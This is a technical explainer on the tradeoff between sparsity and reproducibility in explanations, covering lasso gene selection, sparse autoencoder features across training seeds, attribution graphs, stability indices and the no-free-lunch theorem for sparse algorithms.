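# Is there a tradeoff between the sparsity of explanations and their reproducibility?

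## Sparse explanations and the ways they can fail to repeat

A sparse explanation accounts for something complicated with a short list of items, such as a few genes that predict how a cancer patient will fare or a few patterns inside a language model that lead to its next word. Sparsity is how few items the explanation uses. Reproducibility is the degree to which repeating the procedure with a stated change returns the same items. Statisticians have argued for decades about whether making explanations sparser makes them less reproducible, and interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, have since taken up the question.

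In *Selection instability and coefficient uncertainty in Cox modelling after Lasso selection*, Schemet, Groll and Friedrich-Welz (2026) studied a breast-cancer data set that records the activity of 70 genes in 144 patients, 48 of whom had a metastasis or died. They ran the lasso, a regression method that drops most of the candidate variables, and it selected four genes: QSCN6L1, ZNF533, IGFBP5.1 and PRC1. They then simulated 500 more data sets, with the same gene measurements but new event times, and ran the lasso on each at the same penalty. It selected the same four genes in 3 of the 500 runs.

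Suppose one analyst has the real data and a second has one of the simulated sets. Following the same recipe, they report different genes in 497 of 500 cases. The lasso only finds predictors, but people who read such lists as causes of relapse would get two different explanations. This happened even though the simulation favored the method. Schemet and colleagues drew the new event times from a model fitted with only the four chosen genes, so those four were the correct answer in the simulated data.

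The runs do agree in part, with PRC1 selected in 78.4% of them and QSCN6L1 in 48.6%. Some of the swapping is also fairly harmless, since IGFBP5.1 has a near-duplicate among the candidates, IGFBP5 (correlation 0.978), and either can replace the other in a regression. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) describes how the lasso, given several interchangeable proxies for one hidden variable, tends to pick one of them at random on each fit.

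### The lasso

Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, proposed the method for ordinary linear regression. Given outcomes $y_i$ and predictors $x_{ij}$, it solves

$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\ \sum_{i}\Big(y_i-\alpha-\sum_j \beta_j x_{ij}\Big)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j |\beta_j| \le t .$$

The first part is the usual squared error. The constraint caps the total size of the coefficients, and a smaller $t$ generally leaves fewer of them nonzero. An equivalent form replaces the constraint with the L1 penalty, $\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|$, which is added to the error. A larger $\lambda$ shrinks the coefficients more. For the cancer data, Schemet and colleagues used the Cox version, which keeps the penalty but replaces squared error with a measure of fit for survival times.

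The zeros are easiest to see when the predictors are uncorrelated and suitably scaled. If $b_j$ is the ordinary least-squares coefficient, the lasso coefficient is then

$$\hat\beta_j=\operatorname{sign}(b_j)\,\max(|b_j|-\gamma,\,0),$$

where the cap $t$ determines $\gamma$. Every coefficient moves toward zero by the same amount, and any that would cross zero stops there. Take $\gamma=0.5$ and least-squares coefficients of 2.0, 0.6 and 0.4. The lasso returns 1.5, 0.1 and 0, so it selects the first two variables. Let a new sample shift the last two least-squares values to 0.45 and 0.55, and the lasso returns 1.5, 0 and 0.05. No lasso coefficient has moved by more than 0.1, and yet half of the list is different.

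Tibshirani wanted the lasso to avoid this kind of dilemma. Best-subset selection, which searches for the best small group of predictors, gives readable models, but he called it "extremely variable" because it either keeps a predictor or drops it. Ridge regression is more stable because it penalises squared coefficients, but it sets none of them to zero. His simulations suggested that the lasso had the readability of subset selection and the stability of ridge. The small example above suggests how the lasso's coefficients can be stable even when the list of predictors it selects is not.

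### Sparse autoencoders

A language model computes with long vectors of numbers called activations, and a single entry in a vector often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers train a separate network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned set called a dictionary. A feature is one direction together with the encoder unit that switches it on, and much of the literature calls it a latent.

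In the standard version, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write it, an encoder turns the activation $x$ into feature strengths $z$, and a decoder turns these back into a reconstruction $\hat x$:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}} .$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary. Training minimises

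$$\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1 ,$$

which is reconstruction error plus the lasso's own penalty, now on feature strengths. The lasso's side effect comes along with it: the penalty pushes every active feature toward zero, so that, as *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out, reported strengths come out systematically too low.

Gao and colleagues used TopK instead. The encoder computes a score for every feature, keeps the $k$ highest and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises reconstruction error alone, so there is no $\lambda$ to tune, and the researcher picks $k$ directly. But features that stop reaching the top $k$ also stop receiving any training signal, and can become permanently inactive unless training includes some remedy.

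Refitting can change an SAE's explanations in more ways than a lasso's. The analyst supplies the lasso's candidates, so two runs at least choose from the same 70 genes. An SAE has to learn its candidates as well as choose among them. Once trained, it always returns the same features for the same input, but a second training run may produce a different dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) found that two large SAEs trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features when nothing but the random starting weights differed.

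### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph adds the connections between features for a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds the graph from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but use sparsely active features to predict a processing block's output from its input, rather than to reconstruct an activation. The graph's nodes are the features active on the prompt, the prompt's tokens, the candidate outputs, and error terms for whatever the transcoders miss. An edge from node $s$ to node $t$ has weight $a_s w_{s\to t}$, the source's activation times the strength of its direct linear connection to the target. These connections are linear only because the method holds the model's attention patterns fixed, so the graph doesn't show why the model attended where it did.

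Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prune the graph, keeping the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. Their default settings typically cut the number of nodes tenfold and lose 20% of the behaviour explained. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives a readable example, in which a 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model completes a sentence about someone who handles financial records. In the graph, features for "accountant" feed into features that promote the article "an" before the model has produced either word.

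### Three quantities that people confuse

Sparsity, the number of items active in one explanation, is separate from the size of the pool they come from and from faithfulness, which is how well the explanation matches what it explains. For instance, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained TopK SAEs on the small language model GPT-2 with 64 active features ($k = 64$) and a dictionary of 16,384. Doubling the dictionary while keeping $k$ at 64 would enlarge the pool without changing the sparsity.

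| Explanation | Items active | Pool | A measure of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso on the cancer data (Schemet and colleagues) | 4 genes | 70 genes | Fit to event times in held-out patients |
| TopK SAE on GPT-2 (Gerasimov and colleagues) | 64 features per activation | 16,384 features | Explained variance |
| Attribution graph (Ameisen and colleagues) | Often hundreds of nodes after pruning | 300,000 to 30 million features | Share of behaviour left after pruning |

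Explained variance is one minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the squared error from always guessing the average activation. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction.

Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an SAE has an unlimited dictionary and only one feature is active at a time. The SAE can then place its features so densely that one of them fits any activation. It is as sparse as possible and perfectly faithful, but it has found no structure. Faithfulness does not ensure reproducibility either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that good functional behaviour does not guarantee that the same features will recur.

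Gerasimov and colleagues build new SAEs out of features that recur across seeds and report no tradeoff between stability and explained variance. Their result suggests that stable features need not reconstruct badly, but it leaves open what happens when $k$ changes.

### What can change between runs

A reproducibility figure means little unless we know what varied. The most familiar thing to vary is the data sample. Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), in *Machine Learning*, split 51,808 homes from an American housing survey into ten non-overlapping parts and fitted a lasso to each. They fixed the penalty beforehand so that any differences in the selected variables came from the data, not from new settings. The amount of data can also vary, which is the subject of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*.

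The seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights of a training run, hardly matters for a lasso. The lasso's optimisation problem is convex, so it has one solution (leaving aside ties) and any sound algorithm reaches it. Chance can still affect the result when the analyst chooses the penalty by cross-validation, which splits the data at random. SAE training isn't guaranteed to reach a single solution, and different starting weights can lead to different dictionaries. The order of the training data is another source of variation. Paulo and Belrose kept it fixed to isolate the effect of the seed, but a second laboratory starting from scratch might well change both.

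The penalty setting also matters. When Schemet and colleagues let cross-validation choose a new penalty for each simulated data set, the average list grew from 5.88 genes to 9.24, and the original four genes never reappeared as a set.

Finally there is the method. As Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe, several groups have re-implemented attribution graphs, some with a separate transcoder for each layer and some with transcoders that write to many layers. Research on circuits, the subsets of a model's internal connections that carry out a task, offers even more freedom. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) counts eight choices behind a single circuit:

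- the discovery objective
- the way of disabling a component
- the corrupted inputs used for comparison
- the evaluation metric
- the size threshold
- the wording of the prompt
- the seed
- the level of detail

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) varied several choices at once and collected 330 circuits for one task in GPT-2. Of the 32,491 possible connections, 464 appeared in at least one circuit and only 7 in more than 80% of them. Randomly picked connections would have been spread much more widely, so the searches clearly converge on one part of the model, but they rarely agree on the exact connections. The paper covers only this model and task, and it explicitly does not attribute the instability to seeds.

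### Why anyone wants both

The main argument for sparsity is that it makes explanations easier to read. In Tibshirani's example, the lasso kept three of eight clinical measurements from men with prostate cancer, few enough for a doctor to think about. Ameisen and colleagues prune their graphs for the same reason, but admit that even a pruned graph often contains too much to take in at once.

*Stability Selection* (2008) cites two papers from 2005 on the instability of selected gene sets. Ignoring this instability can also make error bars too narrow. In the cancer data, the usual 90% interval for the effect of IGFBP5.1 runs from 0.121 to 0.517, which excludes zero, but the calculation treats the four genes as if they had been chosen in advance. When Schemet and colleagues repeated the selection inside the calculation, the interval ran from −0.086 to 0.724, which includes zero.

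For language models, reproducibility matters partly for safety. Paulo and Belrose recall the hope that researchers might list every feature in a model and then check, for example, that it will never lie. A list that changes with the seed is a poor basis for such a check. Sensible-looking labels don't make such a list reliable either. Gerasimov and colleagues note that automatic labelling can produce plausible descriptions even for SAEs trained on randomly initialised networks.

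Reproducibility alone is cheap, of course. A procedure that always names all 70 genes repeats perfectly and explains nothing.

### Three versions of the tradeoff

People who say that sparsity costs reproducibility may mean any of three claims, and evidence for one can leave the others untouched.

1. Sparsity makes stability impossible. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, proved a "no-free-lunch" theorem to this effect. Their stability is a worst-case property of a learner's loss when one training example disappears, so whether the theorem also governs lists of variables needs a separate argument.

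2. Sparsity usually lowers reproducibility. This is a claim about tendencies, and Tibshirani's complaint about subset selection is the classic reason to believe it: a rule that keeps or drops each variable can turn a small change in the data into a very different model. A single counterexample would not refute it. The relevant test is to vary sparsity with everything else fixed, over many problems.

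3. Sparsity lowers reproducibility only under certain conditions, such as near-duplicate candidates or weak signals. Schemet and colleagues observe that reliable recovery of the relevant predictors depends on conditions of this kind, and that an analyst with one data set can hardly check them. SAEs supply a reason to take the conditional claim seriously, because there the effect can run backwards: when Paulo and Belrose raised $k$, making their explanations less sparse, the overlap between seeds fell.

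## Measuring whether an explanation repeats

Putting a number on reproducibility takes four decisions, best made in this order:

1. Fix what varies between runs, such as the data sample or the seed, and hold the rest constant.
2. Choose the unit to compare. It could be a single variable, a group of interchangeable variables, a dictionary feature, or a node or edge of a graph.
3. Choose an index that turns many runs into one number.
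4. Work out what value the index would take if the runs agreed only by chance.

Researchers draw a new sample of the data in different ways. *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms* (Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown, 2018) uses bootstrap samples, each made by drawing rows from the original data with replacement until the sample has as many rows as the original. *On the Stability of Feature Selection in the Presence of Feature Correlations* (Sechidis, Papangelou and colleagues, 2019) deletes a random 5% of the rows before each run. Any two of these runs share at least 90% of the original rows, so a selection method tends to look more stable under this scheme than under the bootstrap.

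### Lists of variables

Counting the variables that two lists share favors long lists, because they share more variables by chance. If two runs each pick $k$ of $p$ candidates at random, every variable on the first list has a $k/p$ chance of being on the second, so the lists share $k^2/p$ variables on average. Two lists of 4 genes chosen from 70 would share an average of 0.23 genes, while two lists of 35 would share 17.5, or half the list.

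A researcher who plotted the shared fraction against list length would see the supposed tradeoff, with sparser explanations reproducing worse, even if every list were pure noise.

There is no shortage of better indices. Nogueira and colleagues found at least 15 in the literature, and an R package that offers seven of them with no advice on which to use. They repeat a warning that researchers may drift toward whichever index makes their own method look stable. To narrow the choice, they set five requirements:

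- The index must work for any collection of lists, including lists of different lengths. Some older indices need a fixed length, which rules out the lasso at a fixed penalty.
- It must fall as the selection of individual variables becomes more erratic.
- Its upper and lower limits must not depend on the number of candidates or the length of the lists.
- It must reach its maximum when all the lists are identical, and only then.
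- Its expected value under random selection must be constant.

None of the 15 met all five, so they proposed a new one. Let $M$ be the number of runs, $q_f$ the share of runs that select variable $f$, and $\bar k$ the average list length. The index is

$$\hat\Phi = 1-\frac{\sum_{f=1}^{p}s_f^2}{\bar k\,(1-\bar k/p)},\qquad s_f^2=\frac{M}{M-1}\,q_f(1-q_f).$$

$s_f^2$ is the variance, across runs, of the yes-or-no choice to select variable $f$. It is zero if every run or no run selects the variable, and largest if half of them do. The denominator is the sum these variances would have under random selection. An index of 1 therefore means the runs selected identical lists, and 0 means they agreed no more than chance. With few runs, the index can fall below zero.

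In an example with 10 variables, four runs select two variables each. All four select $x_1$, two also select $x_2$, and the other two also select $x_3$. The variance is 0 for $x_1$ and $\tfrac43\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac13$ for each of $x_2$ and $x_3$, for a total of $\tfrac23$. The denominator is $2\times(1-0.2)=1.6$, so the index is $1-0.667/1.6$, or about 0.58.

Correcting the raw overlap for chance gives the same number. Nogueira and colleagues prove that the average overlap between pairs of lists equals $\bar k-\sum_f s_f^2$, which is 1.33 here. Lists chosen at random would overlap by $2^2/10=0.4$ on average, and the maximum is 2. The observed overlap is therefore $(1.33-0.4)/(2-0.4)=0.58$ of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

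An index computed from a few runs is only an estimate, which Nogueira and colleagues say most work on stability ignores. They provide confidence intervals for their index and a test of whether one method is more stable than another on the same data.

### Variables that stand in for each other

Suppose that $x_2$ and $x_3$ are near-duplicates, like the two IGFBP5 measurements in the breast-cancer data. Then every run selected $x_1$ and one member of the pair, so if we treat the pair as a single item, all four lists are identical and the index rises from 0.58 to 1.

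Someone who wants to know whether the runs found the same signal should prefer the figure of 1, but 0.58 is better for someone about to develop a laboratory test for $x_2$ specifically.

Sechidis and colleagues allow for cases in between. The analyst supplies a matrix $C$ with ones on its diagonal, whose other entries state how far each pair of variables is interchangeable. The corrected index is

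$$\hat\Phi_C = 1-\frac{\operatorname{tr}(CS)}{\operatorname{tr}(C\Sigma^0)},$$

where $S$ holds the variances and covariances of the selections across runs, $\Sigma^0$ holds the values that random selection would give, and $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the diagonal of a matrix. If no variables are interchangeable, this is the earlier index.

In the example, $x_2$ and $x_3$ never appear together, so their selections have a covariance of $-\tfrac13$. If they are fully interchangeable, the covariance term cancels their variances, so the numerator becomes $\tfrac13+\tfrac13-\tfrac23=0$ and the index is 1. If the analyst treats them as half interchangeable, the index is about 0.79.

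Sechidis and colleagues conclude that ordinary indices systematically underestimate stability when variables are correlated. Their conclusion holds if the analyst accepts one correlated variable in place of another. The entries of the similarity matrix $C$ can be correlations or come from expert judgment, for instance that two genes belong to the same metabolic pathway. A $C$ that treats many variables as similar makes almost any method look stable, so it is best to choose $C$ before looking at the runs.

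Correlation may also be the wrong way to judge which variables are interchangeable. *Robust Selection Stability Estimation in Correlated Spaces* points out that two variables' shared contribution to a predictive model doesn't depend only on how correlated they are. Its index pairs variables across runs by their shared contributions.

### Matching the features of two dictionaries

Before measuring whether an explanation repeats across two SAEs, a researcher has to decide which of their features correspond. Genes keep their names from run to run, but feature 2,051 in one SAE has no particular relation to feature 2,051 in another, because reordering an SAE's features doesn't change its output. Researchers also have to match features before they can compare the edges of attribution graphs built on different dictionaries.

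The usual measure is the cosine similarity between two decoder directions,

$$\cos(d,d')=\frac{d\cdot d'}{\|d\|\,\|d'\|},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Many researchers count two features as the same at 0.7 or above. That allows an angle of about 46 degrees, which sounds lax, but in a space of several hundred dimensions two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

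There are two common ways to pair the features. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Best-match pairing matches each feature with its most similar counterpart, even if several features share the same one. Suppose features A1 and A2 have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to B1, but only 0.2 and 0.3 to B2. Best-match pairing matches both with B1, so both count as recovered. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, so only A1 counts.

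On real dictionaries, the two methods mostly agree. Paulo and Belrose found essentially the same fraction of shared features with both. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 97.8% of the features matched by either method were matched by both. They prefer best-match pairing because it needs much less computation.

Neither method works well when a feature splits, so that one feature in the first dictionary corresponds to several in the second. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, use optimal transport for this. They give each feature a weight equal to its share of the dictionary's total squared activation, and treat two features as closer the more they fire together. They then look for the way to move one dictionary's weights onto the other's with the smallest total distance, weighted by the amount moved.

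In one comparison of two small SAEs on texts about families, each SAE had a feature that responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". Almost all of the first feature's weight (98.75%) went to the second feature, but this made up only 54.76% of the second feature's weight. One-to-one matching would have paired the two features and missed the difference in weight.

### Scores for dictionaries and for single features

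Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose one score for a pair of dictionaries, the pairwise mean correlation coefficient. It is the average similarity of the matched features:

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,A')=\frac1n\max_{\text{pairings}}\sum_{(i,j)}\frac{|a_i\cdot a'_j|}{\|a_i\|\,\|a'_j\|},$$

where $n$ is the number of features in each dictionary and the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing. Because of the absolute value, two features that point in opposite directions count as a perfect match. That is an odd choice for SAEs, whose feature strengths are never negative: such features would push a reconstruction in opposite directions.

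For TopK SAEs on the language model Pythia-160M, the score was about 0.80. This is roughly a best case, since Song and colleagues tried several settings and kept the one with the highest score. An average of 0.80 could mean that every pair has a similarity of 0.8, or that most pairs are nearly identical and the rest are unrelated, so it can't be read as the percentage of features that recur. Paulo and Belrose's similarities look more like the second case, with one cluster of close matches and another of features that have no real counterpart.

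Matched features with a higher cosine similarity also tend to have more similar explanations. Song and colleagues had a language model write explanations for matched features and rate how alike the explanations were on a scale of 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.28, pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.12, and the pairs with the lowest cosines averaged 1.71. The trend is clear, although each average is based on only 20 pairs. We can't tell from these averages whether 0.7 is a good cut-off, because the top group covers everything from 0.58 to 1.

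A low score doesn't prove that the features are wrong either. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with room for 160 features on synthetic data that had 80 true ones. The dictionaries matched the true features with a score of 0.95 but matched each other with a score of only 0.77. Because the SAEs had more room than they needed, each run learned a different set of good approximations.

Gerasimov and colleagues score each feature separately. They train $N+1$ SAEs that differ only in seed, choose one as the anchor, and estimate the reappearance probability of its feature $i$ as

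$$\hat p_i=\frac1N\sum_{s=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\Big\{\max_j\cos\big(d_i^{(0)},d_j^{(s)}\big)\ge 0.7\Big\}.$$

This is the share of the other runs that contain a match. In their main experiment $N$ is 95, so a feature with a match in 76 runs scores 0.8. They call a feature stable if it scores at least 0.95, which means at least 91 matches, and unstable if it scores at most 0.05, which means at most four.

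*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) uses a much weaker test of stability, which a feature passes if it has a match in both of two other runs. A feature with a 0.7 probability of reappearing in each run would pass this test about half the time (0.7 × 0.7), but it would almost never reappear in at least 91 of 95 runs.

### What chance would produce

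A raw cosine score, like a raw overlap between lists, is hard to interpret without a baseline. Mean maximum cosine is the average similarity between each feature and its best match. Chance alone gives higher scores in larger dictionaries, because each feature has more possible matches, and in spaces with fewer dimensions, because random directions tend to be more similar. For $m$ random directions in $d$ dimensions, the average best match is at most about $\sqrt{2\ln m/d}$, which is 0.16 for 16,384 features in GPT-2's 768 dimensions.

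Liu applies this kind of correction in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*. In a small transformer with 128 dimensions, the mean maximum cosine between seeds levelled off at 0.73. Random dictionaries would have scored about 0.30, so the result was only 2.44 times chance. In one layer of Pythia-410M, which has 1,024 dimensions, the dictionaries reached 4.3 to 4.7 times chance. By the formula above, that corresponds to a raw score of at most about 0.63 (assuming at most ten features per dimension), which is lower than the small transformer's score even though it is further above chance.

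*PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, likewise reports its matched cosines next to those of two random dictionaries of the same size.

Lim and colleagues use a baseline that keeps more of the real dictionary's geometry. They randomly rotate the whole partner dictionary, which preserves the angles between its features but destroys any correspondence with the first dictionary. No pairing with a rotated partner reached 0.7, so tight clusters of features within a dictionary are not enough to produce a match by chance.

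Both baselines are fairly easy to beat, though. Two SAEs trained on the same activations will probably place their features in the same regions of the space, even if the individual features differ, and neither random nor rotated directions share those regions. A tougher comparison uses other trained features as the wrong partners. (Training SAEs on a randomly initialised language model is a further control.)

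A score above chance also doesn't show what caused the agreement. Liu describes a training method that restarts inactive features. It briefly raised the mean maximum cosine to 0.888 at epoch 10, but the score then fell below that of ordinary training. Lim and colleagues suspect that using the same data order in every run made their seeds easier to match.

### How the criterion moves the result

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* shows how much the reported share can depend on the definition. It compares SAEs trained on small amounts of data with reference SAEs trained on 500 million tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). The Hungarian algorithm pairs their features twice, once by decoder direction and once by encoder direction, which determines what switches a feature on. Under the looser criterion, a feature counts as shared if both runs pair it with the same counterpart.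 The stricter criterion, which follows Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared feature, also requires both cosines to exceed 0.7. The figures are for Google's Gemma-2-2B, and BatchTopK is a version of TopK that spreads its budget of active features over a batch of inputs.

| SAE and training data | Same counterpart | Same counterpart and both cosines above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, 5 million tokens | 66.6% | 2.2% |
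| BatchTopK, 50 million tokens | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU, 5 million tokens | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU, 50 million tokens | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Depending on the criterion, either two thirds of the dictionary in the first row was recovered or almost none of it was. The stricter figure is closer to what most readers would take "the same feature" to mean. The algorithm has to give every feature a partner, even when no good match exists, and agreement on the least bad partner is weak evidence that two features are the same. In one such pair from a ReLU SAE, the feature from the small-data run responded to medical terms, while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code.

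The share of stable features also depends on the cut-off. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised it, the share fell for every type of SAE they tested, but the ranking of the types stayed the same. Comparing types at a common cut-off is therefore safer than relying on any single percentage.

Using the same cut-off for every SAE can still be unfair when sparsity varies, because the typical similarity between features in a dictionary changes with $k$. Lim and colleagues tested for this by setting a separate cut-off for each $k$, based on how similar randomly chosen features were. For their least sparse SAEs, with $k=256$, the share of matched features rose from at most 4.4% to as much as 15%. That was still far below the share for the sparser SAEs, so the cut-off explained only a small part of the gap.

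Reproducibility will tend to look worse when a score counts every feature equally than when it weights features by use, because little-used features account for more than their share of the disagreement between seeds. Suvorikova and colleagues sorted features by their total squared activation. Across six combinations of model and dictionary size, the little-used features that carried 10% of the total activation accounted for 28–40% of the disagreement, while the heavily used ones that carried half of the total activation accounted for only 16–29%.

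Reporting several criteria together makes sense. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) gives the mean maximum cosine, the fraction of features with a match above 0.7, and the fraction that meet the stricter shared-feature definition.

### Same direction, different behaviour

A decoder direction describes what a feature adds to the reconstruction. It doesn't determine when the feature fires. Suvorikova and colleagues measure agreement in firing with

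$$\rho=\frac{\mathbb E[h\,h']}{\sqrt{\mathbb E[h^2]\,\mathbb E[h'^2]}},$$

where $h$ and $h'$ are the two features' strengths on the same inputs. They prove that this can disagree completely with decoder cosine, even when both SAEs reconstruct perfectly. Imagine one feature that fires only on French text and another that adds the same direction only on German text. Their cosine is 1 and their $\rho$ is 0. Conversely, two perpendicular features that always fire together at the same strength have a cosine of 0 and a $\rho$ of 1.

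Trained SAEs seem to do better than this worst case. Lim and colleagues took features whose directions had matched in both other runs and correlated their activations with those of their matches. The median correlation was 0.90 for SAEs with $k$ of 64 or 128, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-closest feature in the other dictionary. The second-closest feature is the tougher baseline because it is also a trained feature from the same region of the space. In these SAEs, at least, features that pass the 0.7 test mostly activate on the same text as their matches.

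That may not be enough for someone who wants to use the features. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) used two image models to compare the effect of removing a feature with the effect of removing its match from another seed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two effects on the model's output was at most 25% of the first effect's squared size. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. The matched pairs included features whose best match was poor. When Li shuffled the matches among trained features, none passed.

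Li also gives a formula for the error at the layer where the removal takes place:

$$\text{error}=1+r^2-2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ the agreement in firing, and $r$ the ratio of the two features' overall strengths. Take a pair that just meets the usual standard, with $c=0.7$, and let it be perfect in every other respect. The error is $1+1-1.4=0.6$, more than twice the tolerance. Even at the most favourable ratio of strengths, a pair needs $c\rho$ of at least 0.87 to get the error down to 0.25.

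On the first set of test images, applying the same tolerance to this layer error mispredicted the full test's result for at most 1.3% of pairs in any setting. A rule that used only directions was wrong for at most 3.4%, but it required a decoder cosine of 0.96.

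## Finding out why a sparse selection is unstable

When a list keeps changing between runs, the analyst needs to know whether the cause is sparse selection in general, the data or the penalty. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, the cause is sparsity itself. Xu and colleagues proved the theorem for the lasso in 2008, and *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2012) states it for sparse algorithms in general: "a sparse algorithm cannot be stable and vice versa."

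### The no-free-lunch theorem

The theorem is about uniform stability. Train a learner on a data set $S$ of $n$ examples to get a predictor $f_S$, then remove example $i$ and train again to get $f_{S\setminus i}$. The learner has a uniform stability bound $\beta_n$ if

$$\big|\ell(f_S,s)-\ell(f_{S\setminus i},s)\big|\le\beta_n\quad\text{for every } S,\ i \text{ and } s,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss at a test point $s$. One bad combination of data set, removed example and test point is enough to make the bound large. Learning theorists want $\beta_n$ to shrink as the data grow, because a bound that shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$ gives strong guarantees about errors on new data. For ridge regression it shrinks like $1/n$.

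Xu and colleagues prove that the lasso's uniform stability bound with $2p$ candidate variables is at least as large as what they call its trivial bound with $p$ candidates. The trivial bound is the largest loss the lasso can incur on a test point whose true outcome is zero, over all allowed data sets and test points. This bound doesn't shrink with more data.

The proof is short:

1. Take the data set and test point $z^*$ that produce the trivial bound, and let $\beta^*$ be the lasso's coefficients on that data set.
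2. Duplicate every column. Moving weight from a variable to its copy changes neither the predictions nor the penalty, so putting all of $\beta^*$ on the originals and putting all of it on the copies are equally good solutions.
3. Add one training example with outcome 0. Give it zeros in the original columns and $z^*$ in the copies. The solution that uses only the originals predicts this example perfectly, so it is still optimal.
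4. Remove the example again. The solution that uses only the copies is now optimal too, and the lasso may return it.
5. Test both solutions on the removed example. The loss is zero for the first and equal to the trivial bound for the second.

Suppose 100 training examples all have $x=1$ and outcome 1. With a penalty of $\lambda=20$ added to the total squared error, the lasso coefficient is 0.9. Now suppose we duplicate the column and add a training example with outcome 0, where the original column is 0 and the copy is 1. The lasso gives the original a coefficient of 0.9 and predicts 0 for the new example. If we leave that example out of training, the lasso may give the 0.9 to the copy instead and predict 0.9 for the example.

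Ridge regression splits the weight equally between the two copies, giving each 0.455, because its penalty adds up squared coefficients and so is smaller for two equal weights than for one large one. With the extra example in the data, the weights are 0.465 and 0.442. Removing the example moves the prediction for it from 0.442 to 0.455, a change of about 0.012. With 1,000 examples and a penalty ten times as large, the change falls to about 0.0012, while the lasso's prediction can still jump by 0.9.

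### How far the theorem reaches

The lasso's jump depends on a tie. The original solution is still optimal after the removal, so the proof works only if the lasso switches to the other optimal solution. A fixed rule for breaking ties doesn't prevent the jump. If the software always breaks ties in favor of the original columns, an adversary can cause the same jump by putting $z^*$ in those columns and the zeros in the copies. Splitting the weight evenly would halve the damage, but then the lasso selects both copies.

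The test point is just as contrived, because each variable equals its copy in all the remaining training data but differs from it at the one point where the loss is measured. If they were equal there too, moving the weight from one to the other would not change any prediction.

That case also shows that a bound on loss doesn't bound the agreement between lists. The lasso could replace every original with its copy, leaving the two lists with nothing in common, without any change in loss. Conversely, an ordinary regression on all the candidates always returns the same list, however much its coefficients vary. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out sparse lists that repeat, although its construction does include a list that changes completely.

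The 2008 paper even contains a result in the lasso's favor. Xu and colleagues show that a version of the lasso, which uses the norm of the errors instead of its square, solves a worst-case problem:

$$\min_\beta\ \max_{\|\delta_j\|_2\le c_j}\ \|y-(X+\Delta)\beta\|_2=\min_\beta\Big\{\|y-X\beta\|_2+\sum_j c_j|\beta_j|\Big\}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is an error in the measurements and $\delta_j$ is its column for variable $j$. The penalty on each variable is the amount of measurement error that the solution guards against. The lasso is robust to bounded errors in the columns of the data, but in the worst case it is not robust to the loss of a row.

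The theorem also does not mean that sparse models must predict badly on new data. *Supervised Metric Learning with Generalization Guarantees* (2013) says that sparse learners lack uniform stability but can be analyzed using algorithmic robustness, a different property that requires similar losses at similar points.

### When a selection resists small changes

Smith and Thakurta, in *Differentially Private Feature Selection via Stability Arguments*, ask directly about the list. They call a lasso selection $k$-stable if adding or removing any $k$ examples leaves the set of selected variables unchanged. They assume that $s$ of the $p$ candidates are relevant, and prove $k$-stability under four main conditions:

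- The relevant variables are not close to being combinations of one another. A constant $\Psi$ measures this, and larger is better.
- The relevant variables do not predict any irrelevant variable too well.
- The noise in the outcome is not strongly correlated with the irrelevant variables.
- Every relevant coefficient is larger than

$$\Phi=\max\left\{\frac{16\sigma}{\Psi}\sqrt{\frac{s\log p}{n}},\ \frac{8ks^{3/2}}{\Psi n}\right\},$$

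where $\sigma$ is the noise level. The first term is what their analysis needs for the lasso to find the right variables at all. The second is the extra price of resisting $k$ changes, and it falls faster as $n$ grows. With enough data, then, the requirement for a correct list also covers resistance to a few altered examples. Both terms rise with $s$, so the guarantee is easier to obtain when fewer variables matter.

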